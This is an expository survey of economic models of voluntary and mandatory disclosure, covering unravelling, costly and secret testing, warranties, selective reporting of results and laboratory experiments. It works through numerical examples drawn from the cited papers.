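Whether this testing does any good depends on what people can do with the result. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes mere foreknowledge from information that raises the value of the product. In the example as it stands, a test provides only foreknowledge. It changes who gets what price but not the products, so the cost of the test is a loss to society.

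Now suppose that a buyer who knows the quality can put the product to better use, which adds 5 to its worth. Under compulsory disclosure the seller gets 55 on average if she tests and 50 if she does not, so she tests exactly when the test costs less than the 5 it adds. If she may keep quiet, testing gains her at least 15.1, because she collects the extra value and also hides the bad results. She will therefore pay 12 for a test that adds only 5. Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure gives socially excessive incentives to acquire information, and that sellers should have a duty to disclose.

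He comes to a different view about buyers. An oil company might survey a farm before making an offer for it. If it had to tell the farmer what it found, the farmer would raise the price, and the company would have no reason to pay for surveys. Without the freedom to keep silent, buyers might not produce this useful information.

Sellers can be in that position as well. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study firms that can investigate the dangers of their own products, at first assuming that the firms are not liable for the harm. For any given amount of knowledge, consumers are better off if firms have to share it. But firms learn more when they can keep bad findings to themselves, and this could make voluntary disclosure the better rule. In the example above, the price captured everything the information was worth, so compulsory disclosure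 gave the seller the right incentive to test. When some of the benefit goes to consumers, compulsory disclosure gives her too little reason to test, and being able to hide bad results may make up the difference.

The case for compulsory disclosure also depends on the seller starting out as ignorant as the buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that owners often know more about their assets than buyers do, even before they investigate. Suppose half of all owners have reason to think that their quality is above 50 and the other half that it is below, and that neither can prove it without a test. The law makes them publish any result, and the information is mere foreknowledge. If nobody tests, everyone gets 50. The owners who expect high quality can get 75 on average by testing, so they will pay 20 for a test, which brings back the wasteful testing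 even with the law in force. Buyers then assume that an untested product comes from the lower half and pay 25.

Aghamolla and Matsuno (2026), in *Mandatory vs. voluntary disclosure in the dynamic market for lemons*, give another reason for caution about such laws. In their model, a seller with private information meets privately informed buyers over time and can reveal or withhold what happened in earlier trade. Buyers learn less when she has this choice than when she must disclose, but total welfare can be higher.

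### Which test to run

A seller can usually choose among several tests, and if she shows no result, the buyer may not know which she took. DeMarzo and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who sends a paper to a journal before looking for an academic job. The student lists an invitation to revise on the CV but leaves out a rejection, so employers who see nothing cannot tell whether the journal turned the paper down, has yet to reply, or never received it.

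In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, any test may fail to give a result, and the buyer cannot verify a failure. Suppose one test gives the exact quality half of the time and another gives it 90% of the time. If buyers expect the unreliable test, they pay 41.4 when the seller shows no result. A seller who secretly took the reliable test would get 56.9 on average, because she would have good results to show more often and would still get 41.4 when she kept quiet. So buyers cannot keep expecting the unreliable test. If they expect the reliable one, they pay 24.0 for silence, and the seller gets 50 on average but would get only 38.5 by switching to the unreliable test. The equilibrium choice is therefore the reliable test, which has the lower price for silence. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that this holds generally, so the minimum principle covers the choice of test as well as the choice of what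 to show.

The seller gains nothing from the reliable test. She gets 50 on average with either test, so if the reliable one costs 5, she is left with 45. If buyers could see which test she took, she could take none and be paid 50. Because they can't, she takes the reliable test, and they expect her to.

The principle favours reliable tests but not detailed ones. If the test that works half of the time is replaced by a pass/fail version with a pass mark of 41.4, the sellers who would have shown an exact result show a pass instead, and buyers pay each of them 70.7, the average quality of those who pass. The same sellers stay silent and receive the same price as before. On average the seller does equally well, so she takes the cruder test if it is even slightly cheaper or more reliable. She needs a test only to prove that she does not belong with the silent sellers. In the original form of unravelling,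 the buyer learned the exact quality of every product, but here he may learn only that a product's quality is above 41.4.

The buyer would learn more from a harder test. DeMarzo and colleagues measure this by the average squared gap between price and true quality, which is about 656 with a pass mark of 41.4 and reaches its minimum of about 608 with a pass mark of 61.8. The higher mark is more informative because a seller who barely passes the lower one is closer in quality to those who fail than to those near the top. No seller would choose the higher mark voluntarily, since a result of 50 is worth showing when a seller who shows nothing gets a price of about 42. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore argue that a regulator could make prices more accurate by setting a minimum standard for certificates. In a version of the model where testing costs some sellers more than others, a higher standard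 also leads fewer sellers to pay for a test.

The more likely a test is to give a result, the lower the pass mark sellers choose. If the test gives a result 99% of the time, they choose a pass mark of 9.1, and if it always gave one, a pass would mean almost nothing. This assumes that sellers know nothing about quality before they test. When they have some private idea of it, DeMarzo and colleagues find that those with bad news still choose the easy test, while those with good news set themselves apart by taking a harder one.

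### Testing in secret

Secret testing harms the seller in these models but benefits the buyer. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) let the seller design any test, with more informative tests costing more, and then decide whether to pay someone to certify the result. If the buyer can observe her testing, she prefers to learn nothing. If the testing is hidden, and neither it nor certification costs too much, she cannot resist testing, and he gains from what she discloses. They prove that he is never better off when he can observe the testing.

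Their seller also chooses crude evidence. She learns only whether the news is good or bad, has good news certified, and says nothing about bad news. This remains true as the cost of learning shrinks towards zero, and the outcome approaches the worst of the many equilibria that exist when learning is free. Shishkin studied free tests that sometimes produce no result, and found that the seller picks a pass/fail test if this happens rarely. If it happens often, she picks a test that reveals the exact quality only in a middle range.

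When certification is free, the seller does best to learn nothing and have the certifier confirm this, which gives her the average price. She can thus prove her ignorance, which the uninformed sellers in Dye's model cannot do. A small fee removes this option and may leave the buyer better off.

These sellers test once, but in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) the sender can keep testing in secret for as long as he likes. He must show his results in order and can hide only those after some point, as when a researcher reports data only up to a certain date. In Lou's example, a professor wants a raise, and there is a one-in-five chance that his research is good. The dean gives a small raise, worth 1 to him, if she puts that chance above two in five, and a big one, worth 1.2, if she puts it at four in five or higher.

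If the dean could see every test, the professor would choose one that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. A pass would bring her estimate that the research is good to exactly two in five, he would get the small raise half the time, and his average payoff would be 0.5. This plan fails if he can test in secret, for the same reason as with Dai and colleagues' drug firms. After a pass, he would run a second test and show it only if it went well, so a pass would no longer persuade the dean.

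The professor can solve this problem with a harder test, which bad research passes only one time in sixteen. A pass now raises the dean's estimate that the research is good to four in five and earns the big raise, so he has nothing to gain from looking further, and the dean can take the result at face value. Lou proves that a sender in this position may as well run a single test, provided that no result would tempt him to run another. The professor passes a quarter of the time (the draft gives 40%, but its odds imply 25%), and his average payoff falls to 0.3. The dean does better, since the public test only made her indifferent about giving a raise.

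## When quality cannot be verified or only part of the evidence can be shown

Lou's professor can hide test results but cannot invent them. If nobody could check sellers' claims, every seller in the example with qualities between 0 and 100 would claim a quality of 100. The buyer would ignore the claims and pay each seller 50.

When quality cannot be verified, the unravelling proof fails at its first step. Grossman begins from the condition that no seller accepts less than her true quality is worth, because she can state that quality and get the full price for it. This holds only if nobody else can make the same statement, so Grossman requires that a buyer who hears one exact quality always believes it. If a seller with quality 10 can also say "exactly 90", the buyer has no reason to pay 90 to people who say so, and the seller with quality 90 cannot refuse the average price. In the five-quality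 example, the buyer is still right on average, so the five prices must add up to 15. But the seller with quality 5 can no longer insist on getting 5, and a price of 3 for everybody satisfies all the remaining conditions.

When the buyer cannot verify claims, silence also stops being bad news. A blank label on a box of apples was suspicious because a seller with even one apple could have promised one. If a seller can promise a hundred apples on an empty box, the buyer learns nothing from a blank label.

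Grossman considers facts that would cost too much to explain or check, such as what kind of driver previously owned a used car. He takes the extreme case in which checking costs more than the difference in value between the best and worst products.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Even if nobody can check a product's quality, everybody may be able to see whether it breaks down, so a manufacturer can promise to pay if it does. Similarly, a doctor can offer a patient a guarantee against an illness returning. A lawyer can charge much less for a lost case than for a won one, which is simpler than explaining why past losses were not the lawyer's fault.

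In Grossman's model, quality is the probability that the product works. Suppose a machine is worth 100 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it breaks down. The buyer has savings of 100 and dislikes risk, valuing a sum of money at its square root. A full warranty pays him 100 after a breakdown, so he is equally well off whether or not the machine works. He will therefore pay up to 100 for a machine with a full warranty without knowing its quality. At that price, a seller whose machines work 90% of the time keeps an average of 90 per machine after paying claims, and one whose machines work half the time keeps 50.

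Suppose a seller offers a machine with no warranty for 80. A buyer who was sure it worked 90% of the time would accept, since he would pay up to about 86 for it. But a seller with machines that good could keep 90 by offering full cover, so she would not settle for 80. Only sellers whose machines work less than 80% of the time gain by making this offer. Their machines are worth less than 80 to the buyer on average, so he refuses.

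Partial cover fails for the same reason. If a seller asks 90 for a machine with a warranty that pays 60, she does better than with full cover only if the machine works less than 75% of the time. At exactly 75%, the buyer would expect 75 from the machine and 15 from the warranty, which only matches the price and leaves him bearing some risk. With a worse machine, he would lose money on average.

The argument works for any price and any level of cover. A buyer who pays 100 for a fully covered machine is no better off than if he had not bought, so anything a seller earns beyond what she would earn with full cover is a loss to him. She would offer less cover only if she earned more that way, so the buyer should turn down such an offer.

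Every seller offers the same contract, so the buyer never finds out how good his machine is, but he doesn't need to. With the warranty, each seller earns the same as she would under unravelling, which is what her own product is worth (90 or 50 here) instead of a common average.

Competition among sellers also leads to full cover, but buyers pay less for it. If sellers whose machines work 90% of the time can supply the whole market, the price of a fully covered machine falls to 10, their average payout per machine. A seller whose machines work only half of the time would lose 40 on each one at that price, so she stays out.

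### Why warranties are not everywhere

Grossman assumes that the buyer cannot affect whether the product fails. Otherwise, a fully covered buyer, who loses nothing when the product breaks, would have little reason to look after it. He notes that his argument can hold without the assumption, but only if the best contract when quality is known would provide the same cover whatever the quality.

He found it "surprising that they are not used even more often", and doubted that careless buyers explained this, because insurance companies cover many of the same risks. People can buy health insurance, but usually not from their doctor, and theft insurance, but not from the firm that sold them the burglar alarm. An insurer that charges everyone the same whichever doctor or alarm they choose gives good sellers no advantage. The terms would reflect a seller's quality only if she provided the cover herself.

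Part of the answer may be that many people never make a claim. In *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission, Golding (1982) studies firms that choose how well to build their products. A firm improves its product until a further improvement would cost more than the payouts it saves. A warranty of 80 that half of the buyers would use therefore gives the firm the same incentive as a warranty of 40 that all of them would use. Buyers who never claim still choose a product with a warranty, because a firm that sold only to them would have no payouts to avoid, and its quality would collapse. By paying for cover they do not use, they subsidize the buyers who do claim. Golding finds that many combinations of warranty and quality are possible in equilibrium.

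In a second version of the model, firms also decide how much of a customer's time a claim will take. Golding finds that they have no incentive to minimize this time, even though doing so would cost them nothing. If all firms made claiming as easy as possible, a new firm could offer a larger payment for a claim that takes longer. It would attract the few buyers with time to spare, along with some of those who never claim and rely on others to hold the firm to its promise. Firms with a reputation to protect have more reason to settle claims promptly.

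### The best of many results

Some sellers can prove only part of what they know. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N pieces of data. Each piece is an independent draw, and high results are more typical of good products. There is an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the k most favourable results (Proposition 7).

The buyer still takes a vague report of any result at its lowest possible value, and if the seller reports fewer than k results, he assumes that everything she left out is as bad as it could be. If she reports k, he knows that she could not report more, so he concludes only that the others are no better than the worst one she showed. The seller therefore has good reason to report her top k. Replacing any of them with a lower result would make the evidence he sees worse, and might also lower his opinion of the results he cannot see.

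Suppose that k is 1 and a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A test gives it a score between 0 and 100. A bad product is equally likely to get any score, so it gets 90 or less 90% of the time. A good product tends to score higher. Its chance of getting a given score or less is the square of the bad product's chance, so it gets 90 or less only 81% of the time. A score of exactly 90 is 1.8 times as likely to come from a good product as from a bad one.

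If the seller has run one test and shows a score of 90, the odds that the product is good are 1.8 to 1, or 64%. If she has run three and shows only the best score, a 90, the other two were 90 or less. A score of 90 or less is slightly more likely from a bad product, so each hidden score multiplies the odds by 81/90, or 0.9. With ten tests, the nine hidden scores reduce the odds to 0.7 to 1.

| Tests the seller has run | Chance the product is good if the best score is 90 | Best score that leaves the odds even | Bad products with at least one score above 90 |
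|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 50 | 10% |
| 3 | 59% | 79 | 27% |
| 10 | 41% | 93 | 65% |

When a buyer can look at only one score, a seller shows her best. A score of 90 is then good news if she has run one test but bad news if she has run ten. A seller whose other nine scores were all 89 would like to show them, but she can't, so the buyer has to treat her like every other seller whose best score is 90.

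### Whether selection harms the buyer

In this example, the buyer learns exactly as much from the best of ten tests as from a single test. Suppose he wants to judge correctly, as often as possible, whether a product is good. He should accept scores above 50 with one test and best scores above 93 with ten, and in both cases he is right 62.5% of the time.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare selected results with the same number of randomly chosen ones. When each result is the true quality plus random noise, they find that whether selection makes the results more informative to the buyer depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise follows the normal distribution (a bell curve), a buyer who sees one result learns more when the seller has picked it from a larger stock. If it follows the exponential distribution, which has a sharp lower limit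 and a long upper tail, he learns less. The size of the stock makes no difference only under the Gumbel distribution, and the test scores above are that case on a different scale.

The table shows how often a buyer who sees only the best result judges the product correctly when good products score one point higher than bad ones on average and the noise has a standard deviation of one point.

| Results the seller can choose from | Normal noise | Exponential noise |
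|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 82% |
| 3 | 75% | 71% |
| 10 | 81% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 68% |

With exponential noise, the low results are the useful ones. If bad products cannot score below 0 and good ones cannot score below 1, any score below 1 proves that the product is bad. A single test of a bad product gives such a score 63% of the time, but when the seller can show the best of ten results, only 1% of bad products are caught this way. Normal noise has a thinner upper tail, so the best of many results varies less from one seller to another, and the gap between good and bad products is clearer. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that an unlimited stock of results reveals quality completely under some kinds of noise, including the normal, but not under others.

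They apply the same comparison to exam candidates who choose which questions to answer and to researchers who give a new treatment to the healthiest patients. An examiner may therefore learn more by letting candidates choose.

Regulators face this choice when they decide how much freedom to give a seller who can prove only some of what she knows. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) shows that, under certain circumstances, limiting her freedom makes disclosure more informative and leads to better decisions. The table suggests when this might happen. When the seller has ten results, a rule naming in advance the one test she must report would raise the buyer's success rate from 69% to 82% with exponential noise, but lower it from 81% to 69% with normal noise.

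The buyer can also benefit from a limit on how many results the seller may show. Di Tillio and colleagues find that without a limit, full unravelling returns and the seller shows every result. But if each result is costly to examine, and the noise is of a kind that makes the best of many results very accurate, the buyer may do better by committing to look at only a few.

### Records with a missing beginning

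The argument so far assumes that the buyer knows how many results the seller has. An investor looking at a hedge fund's record often does not know this. New funds trade on their own money for an incubation period before they accept outside clients, and outsiders do not know when that period began. A manager can therefore leave out the early weeks, although she cannot cut bad weeks from the middle. Shaofei Jiang's *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* models this as a game in which every week shown is genuine but nobody can prove that a record is complete.

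Suppose good and bad funds are equally common. A good fund has a good week two times in three, and a bad fund one time in three. The length of the incubation period is random and averages nine weeks. An investor who knew he was seeing the whole record would care only about the lead, which is the number of good weeks minus the number of bad ones. Each extra week of lead would double the odds that the fund is good.

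Jiang shows that in equilibrium a manager's payoff depends on the largest lead she can show over any stretch of weeks up to the present. About 78% of good funds and 39% of bad ones can show a lead of at least one week. If a manager cannot show one, the investor puts the chance that her fund is good at 26%.

| Largest lead | Whole record known | Some weeks may be missing, average length 9 weeks | Some weeks may be missing, average length 99 weeks |
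|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26% | 5% |
| 1 | 67% | 41% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 59% | 18% |
| 3 | 89% | 74% | 31% |

A one-week lead is now bad news. Investors' doubts never go away completely, because even the longest record may leave out earlier weeks. Jiang proves that the manager does worse the longer investors expect the period to have been, provided each week remains equally informative. If they expect it to be extremely long, almost nothing she shows will persuade them.

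Managers nevertheless show some bad weeks that they could have left out. The equilibrium is truth-leaning, like those of Hart and colleagues, so an investor who sees an unexpected record takes it at face value. Suppose every manager without a lead showed a blank record, and investors therefore put the chance of a good fund at 26%. A manager whose only week was bad would do better to show it, because investors who took it at face value would put the chance at 33%. Managers with worse records would then cut theirs down to a single bad week. In equilibrium, managers without a lead show several kinds of record, including blank ones, in proportions that lead investors to draw the same conclusion from each, so those who show bad weeks are not harmed by doing so.

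### Good news that reveals a gap

In Dye's model, a seller who is more likely to have a report is less selective about showing it. In *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, Antić and Pei (2026) find the opposite for people who may have many reports. In their main example, parents want their children to study harder than the children would choose to. Each parent has one experience that is evidence about whether hard work is worthwhile, and may also have heard stories from the previous generation. Parents can leave stories out but cannot make them up. Sometimes the child hears nothing and cannot tell whether the parent kept quiet or the message was lost.

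Suppose that if hard work pays, 30% of experiences are strongly encouraging, 40% are mildly encouraging and 30% are discouraging. If it does not, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. A mildly encouraging story is then 4/3 times as likely when hard work pays, so by itself it should make a child more confident that it does. But if parents pass on every encouraging story and leave out the discouraging ones, a child who hears one more story can infer one more interval in which earlier generations may have left out discouraging experiences. These are more common when hard work does not pay, so each interval is evidence that it does not.

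The effect of an extra interval depends on how reliably messages get through. If two in three get through, an extra interval multiplies the odds that hard work pays by 3/4, which cancels the benefit of the mild story. If nine in ten get through, the chain of stories goes back further, the intervals are likely to hide more, and each interval multiplies the odds by 0.63. Telling a mild story then lowers the child's opinion of hard work, so parents stop telling it. They still tell the strongly encouraging stories, which are three times as likely when hard work pays as when it doesn't.

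Antić and Pei prove that as messages become almost certain to get through, parents conceal everything except the most favourable kind of experience. They consider only equilibria in which nobody is indifferent between two choices. In these equilibria, replacing a story with a more favourable one must always improve the child's opinion, or parents must tell every story above some threshold and none below it, or both. Parents may also tell no stories in equilibrium. The result differs from Dye's because his seller has at most one report, so when she shows it the buyer knows that she is hiding nothing.

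Antić and Pei find that, in the most informative equilibrium with a fixed threshold, children learn steadily more from their parents' stories as communication improves, even though parents tell fewer kinds of story.

The results for threshold equilibria also hold for one sender and one receiver when the number of reports is random. A seller with one mildly favourable report may therefore do better by withholding it if the buyer expects her to have many. This depends on how the buyer reacts to an unexpected report. Antić and Pei point out that their conditions can conflict with the truth-leaning rule in Jiang's model. Under that rule, a buyer who unexpectedly saw one mildly favourable report would take it at face value, and the seller would gain by showing it.

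## When disclosure is costly

In most of the examples so far, a seller with evidence could show it for free. In practice, she may have to pay an auditor, or disclosure may give useful information to a competitor. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, asked whether a free market gives businesses enough incentive to disclose quality when disclosure is costly. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, restates his 1983 model, in which a manager decides whether to tell investors something that bears on the firm's value. In both models, the seller is known to be informed and cannot lie.

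### The threshold

Let quality again be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, and suppose that showing the certificate costs c. A seller with quality x gets x − c if she shows it and the price of silence if she does not. She therefore discloses if her quality is at least c above the price of silence. Call this threshold t. The silent sellers have qualities between 0 and t, so the buyer pays them the average, t/2. A seller exactly at the threshold gets the same either way:

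t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If the certificate costs 10, sellers with quality below 20 stay silent and buyers pay them 10. The best sellers still disclose first. When a silent seller gets 50, those with quality above 60 disclose. The price without a certificate then falls to 30, so those above 40 disclose, and then to 20, so those above 30 disclose. The price keeps falling toward 10 but not below it, because low-quality sellers earn more by staying silent. A seller with quality 15, for example, would have only 5 left after paying for the certificate.

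For other distributions, the average quality below t replaces t/2. Smith shows in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that at least one such threshold exists if the cost is smaller than the gap between the best and average quality, which is 50 here. If the cost is larger, nobody discloses.

With only a few possible qualities, a small cost may make no difference. In the five-quality example, a cost of 0.4 would still leave only the seller with quality 1 silent. When quality varies continuously down to zero, the gain from disclosing shrinks to zero near the bottom, so any cost leaves some sellers silent. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* finds the same result when people certify how recent their information is. The older the information, the less one more day matters, so those with the oldest information do not pay to prove its age.

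Sellers disclose more when the buyer has more to learn. Suppose the seller has only a rough idea of quality, so that her estimate always lies between 25 and 75. If disclosure costs 10, the threshold is 45 and 60% of sellers disclose, compared with 80% in the original example. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports a similar 1990 result of Verrecchia's, that more precise information lowers the threshold because withholding it does the firm more harm.

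The cost may also fall over time, for example when a secret loses its value to competitors. If the cost drops from 10 to 5, sellers with quality between 10 and 20 disclose late instead of never. Verrecchia's 1983 paper used this to explain why managers might delay bad news that they will eventually have to publish.

### Too much disclosure

In the example, 80% of sellers spend 10 each on certificates. Buyers still pay 50 on average, so sellers keep an average of 42. If they could all promise to stay silent, they would keep 50. The average of 8 spent on certificates is also a loss to society, as with tests that provide only foreknowledge.

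Each seller who discloses considers only her own price, although her disclosure lowers the price paid to sellers who don't disclose. Sellers with qualities between 20 and 60 are left with less than 50 after paying for a certificate.

| Cost of disclosing | Disclosure threshold | Price of silence | Sellers who disclose | Average left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 80% | 42 |
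| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 37.5 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 20% | 42 |
| 50 or more | none | 50 | 0% | 50 |

A cheaper certificate can increase the waste. If the cost falls from 40 to 25, so many more sellers buy one that average spending across all sellers rises from 8 to 12.5.

Jovanovic concludes that sellers disclose more than is socially optimal, whether or not the information has purely private value. For example, if knowing the quality adds 5 to the product's value, the threshold falls to 10, so 90% of sellers now each spend 10 on disclosure that adds 5 in value.

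His remedy is for the government to subsidize sales made without disclosure. In the original example, with a cost of 10, a subsidy of 40 would be enough to stop disclosure. A silent seller would get 50 from the buyer and 40 from the government, and even a seller with quality 100 could do no better by paying for a certificate. Jovanovic finds no support for mandatory disclosure. If a law made every seller buy a certificate, sellers would keep 40 on average, less than under voluntary disclosure. He also warns that the results seem to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent quality.

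Verrecchia argues that if firms let managers decide whether to disclose, even though ruling out disclosure in advance would be better for the firms, then the firms must have some reason that the models leave out.

### Fees and rivals

A fixed cost describes an audit fee well. Smith gives the example of a firm that has a good idea of its carbon emissions but must hire an auditor to convince the market. The cost of disclosing information that rivals can use differs in two ways. Rivals or their customers may gain what the firm loses, so the cost to the firm need not be a loss to society, and the size of the cost depends on the news.

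In one of Verrecchia's models, two firms sell the same product and only one of them knows how strong demand will be. Suppose the price is 20, plus a demand term between −10 and 10, minus the two firms' total output, and production costs nothing. If the informed firm reveals that the term is 10, both firms produce 10 and each earns 100. If its rival had stayed ignorant and planned for average demand, the informed firm would have earned 136.

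Investors cannot see this advantage, however. If the firm never disclosed, they would value it at its average earnings of 52.8. A manager who has good news and wants a high share price today therefore reveals it and gets a valuation of 100. Unravelling is then complete, because a manager whose news is only slightly better than the worst tips off the rival only slightly by disclosing it. Full disclosure leaves the firm with 48.1 on average, so it would have preferred a policy of silence.

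Other assumptions give other results. Smith suggests asking whether good news for the firm is also good news for its competitors. If the firm discloses that it has found a cheaper way to produce, a rival may cut output, which gives the firm a further benefit from disclosing. If the firm discloses strong demand for a product they both sell, the rival expands. News of strong demand can also attract new competitors. In a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, information unravels if the market is already optimistic or entry is cheap, since a competitor will probably enter anyway. If entry is expensive or the market is pessimistic, the firm may keep quiet.

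Even a small disclosure cost can have a large effect if buyers will soon get information from elsewhere. In *Inside and outside information*, Quigley and Walther (2017) study a bank that can prove its soundness before investors see the result of an official stress test. The strongest banks expect to do well in the test, so they stay silent to avoid the cost. Investors who know this think better of silent banks, which leads more good banks to stay silent. Quigley and Walther call this reverse unravelling, and they find that a small improvement in the stress test can cause a sudden drop in what banks disclose.

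### Damages for silence

The law can make disclosure expensive, as when investors sue over a forecast, or it can make silence expensive. A penalty for silence looks like a negative cost of disclosure, but it may not bring out more information, because buyers who expect a refund pay more for a silent seller's product, as in Dye's 2017 model.

In *Damages and Materiality*, Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) describe later work that qualifies this result. Schantl and Wagenhofer assume that managers who hide bad news also lose reputation. In this model, managers disclose good news and very bad news but withhold news in between, and larger damages need not reduce disclosure. In Choi and Spier's model, stronger liability discourages firms from raising money for projects they privately know to be poor.

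Gietzmann and Ostaszewski model a firm between two compulsory reports. The manager receives news at random times and may publish or withhold it. As the silence continues, investors grow more suspicious and the share price falls. Suppose it falls from 100 to 80 and the next report then shows that the firm is worth 60. The fall to 80 already reflected investors' suspicion, so in this model they can claim only for the remaining 20. The court can calculate this from the share price and the report alone, whereas in earlier models it eventually discovered what the manager had known.

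As long as managers publish only news that beats the current price, Dye's result holds, and higher damages reduce disclosure. But if damages are high enough, managers switch to publishing everything they learn. They switch at lower damages if the law also sets a higher materiality threshold, so that the price must fall further before investors can sue. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski therefore recommend setting damages and the materiality threshold together.

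The threat of lawsuits can also make firms disclose less good news. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find this in a model where a firm's value changes over time and the firm risks litigation for hiding bad news. The 0-to-100 example with a cost of 10 shows why. If the law forced sellers with qualities below 20 to disclose, buyers would think better of silent sellers, and those with qualities between 20 and 40 would stay silent and get a price of 30. Only 60% of sellers would then pay to publish good news, instead of 80%. If bad news is of no use to rivals and costs nothing to publish, the law lowers average spending on disclosure from 8 to 6, and buyers still learn the exact quality of 80% of products. Marinovic and Varas conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is useful to rivals.

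### Costs that only the seller knows

A buyer may not know what disclosure would cost a particular seller. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, let the cost vary and assume that only the seller knows hers. She discloses if her quality minus her cost is at least the price of silence P, which must therefore satisfy

P = E[x | x < P + c],

the average quality of sellers who do better by staying silent. If everyone has the same cost, this is Verrecchia's model. If the cost is either zero or infinite, it is Dye's, because a seller who has no certificate is in the same position as one who could never afford to show it.

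An equilibrium with full disclosure exists if and only if the cost of disclosure never exceeds the value disclosed, taking the lowest possible value as zero. Under full disclosure, the buyer would pay nothing to a silent seller, so a seller whose certificate costs more than her product is worth prefers silence. A fixed cost of 10 violates this condition because it exceeds the value of any product with quality below 10. A cost equal to a tenth of the quality satisfies it, so every seller whose product has positive value discloses, even though she pays to do so.

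Even when the condition holds, full disclosure may not be the only equilibrium. Suppose the cost is 60% of the quality. If buyers pay nothing for a silent seller's good, everybody discloses. If they pay 50, nobody does, because even the seller with quality 100 would keep only 40 after disclosing. Bertomeu and colleagues argue for the equilibrium with the highest price for silence, since sellers who would gain from it could credibly ask buyers to interpret silence that way. Smith shows that when disclosure has a fixed cost, no seller is worse off in an equilibrium with a higher threshold. Sellers who are silent in both equilibria get a higher price, those who disclose in both get the same payoff, and the rest could get the same payoff by disclosing but prefer silence.

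Akerlof's used cars fit the model too. An owner who keeps her car is like a seller who discloses at a cost of a third of the car's value to a buyer. Because this cost is below half that value, in the only equilibrium every owner "discloses", meaning that no cars are sold.

Sellers can sometimes get around the condition by publicly wasting money. With a fixed cost of 10, a seller with quality 6 could visibly spend 6 on something useless, and buyers could take this as proof of quality 6. She would end up with nothing, the same as if she had stayed silent. This is an equilibrium, and it reveals every quality. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that sellers would settle on it, because they might do better if some of them stayed silent.

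Varying costs also explain why firms publish bad news. Suppose half of sellers face a cost of 10 and the other half a cost of 30. A silent seller then receives a price of 22.4, so the first group discloses quality of at least 32.4 and the second discloses quality of at least 52.4. A seller with quality 35 may disclose while one with quality 50 stays silent. With a single known cost, no seller below the threshold would disclose.

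Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to 19,060 yearly observations of firms whose managers could issue earnings forecasts. Many of the forecasts were bad news. They estimate that the cost of disclosure averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 4.0, both measured in standard deviations of earnings surprises. With that spread, about a third of firms would have a negative cost, so they would gain from disclosing even if it did not raise the share price. These estimates assume that the cost is unrelated to the news. Without that assumption, the data are consistent with a range of values.

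### Two kinds of silence

The buyer can be sure that a silent seller's product is poor when disclosure has a known cost, but not when the seller may be uninformed. The table compares a certificate that costs 10 with a free one that only half of sellers have.

| | Certificate costs 10 | Half of sellers have no certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Price of silence | 10 | 41.4 |
| Possible quality of a silent seller's product | 0 to 20 | 0 to 100 |
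| Chance that it is above 50 | 0% | 35% |
| Average left to sellers after costs | 42 | 50 |
| Informed sellers who disclose | 80% | 59% |
| The same, if quality runs only from 25 to 75 | 60% | 59% |

The last two rows help tell the explanations apart. Greater uncertainty about quality increases disclosure if certificates are costly, but makes no difference if some sellers have no certificate. Smith suggests looking at what the firm must know. A company that blacks out passages of a contract it has to file clearly knows what they say, so it is more likely hiding them because disclosure is costly. A drug company that has announced no trial result may not have one yet.

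## Laboratory tests of how people read silence

When a real firm stays silent, outsiders can rarely tell whether disclosure would have cost it something, whether it had anything to disclose, or whether it expected customers to infer little from its silence. A laboratory experiment can rule out the first two explanations. The experimenter gives one participant, usually called the sender, a fact that she can reveal for free or withhold but cannot misstate, and makes sure the other participant, the receiver, knows this. If the sender still withholds news that the theory predicts she will reveal, the cause must lie in how the two reason or what they want.

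In one of the earliest of these experiments, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989, *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-Bid Auctions*) set up small markets in which sellers knew the quality of an item and bidders did not. A seller could reveal the quality or sell the item blind. The markets did not reach the equilibrium at once, but over time sellers stopped selling their better items blind, and the price of blind items fell along with their quality. Forsythe and colleagues found that a model in which buyers "assume the worst" predicted behaviour well. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) note in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* that the learning took 16 to 22 rounds and that some sellers were still holding back at the end.

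### Five secret numbers

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) wanted a simpler test than an auction, where bidders can make mistakes that have nothing to do with disclosure. A computer draws a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to the sender. She either reports it or skips, so the receiver sees the true number or a blank. He then guesses the number in steps of one half. He earns more the closer his guess is, and she earns more the higher it is, whatever the true number. She earns 57 units if he guesses 3 and 17 if he guesses 2, but loses 29 if he guesses 1.

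This is the earlier example with five qualities in another form, so in equilibrium a receiver who sees a blank guesses 1.

The main experiment had 324 participants, most of them undergraduates, at a Harvard laboratory. Each played 45 rounds anonymously, with a new random partner every round. In one group, people kept the same role throughout and got no feedback between rounds. In a second, they switched between the two roles at random, also without feedback. In a third, they also switched roles, but after each round both partners saw the true number, the guess and their own earnings.

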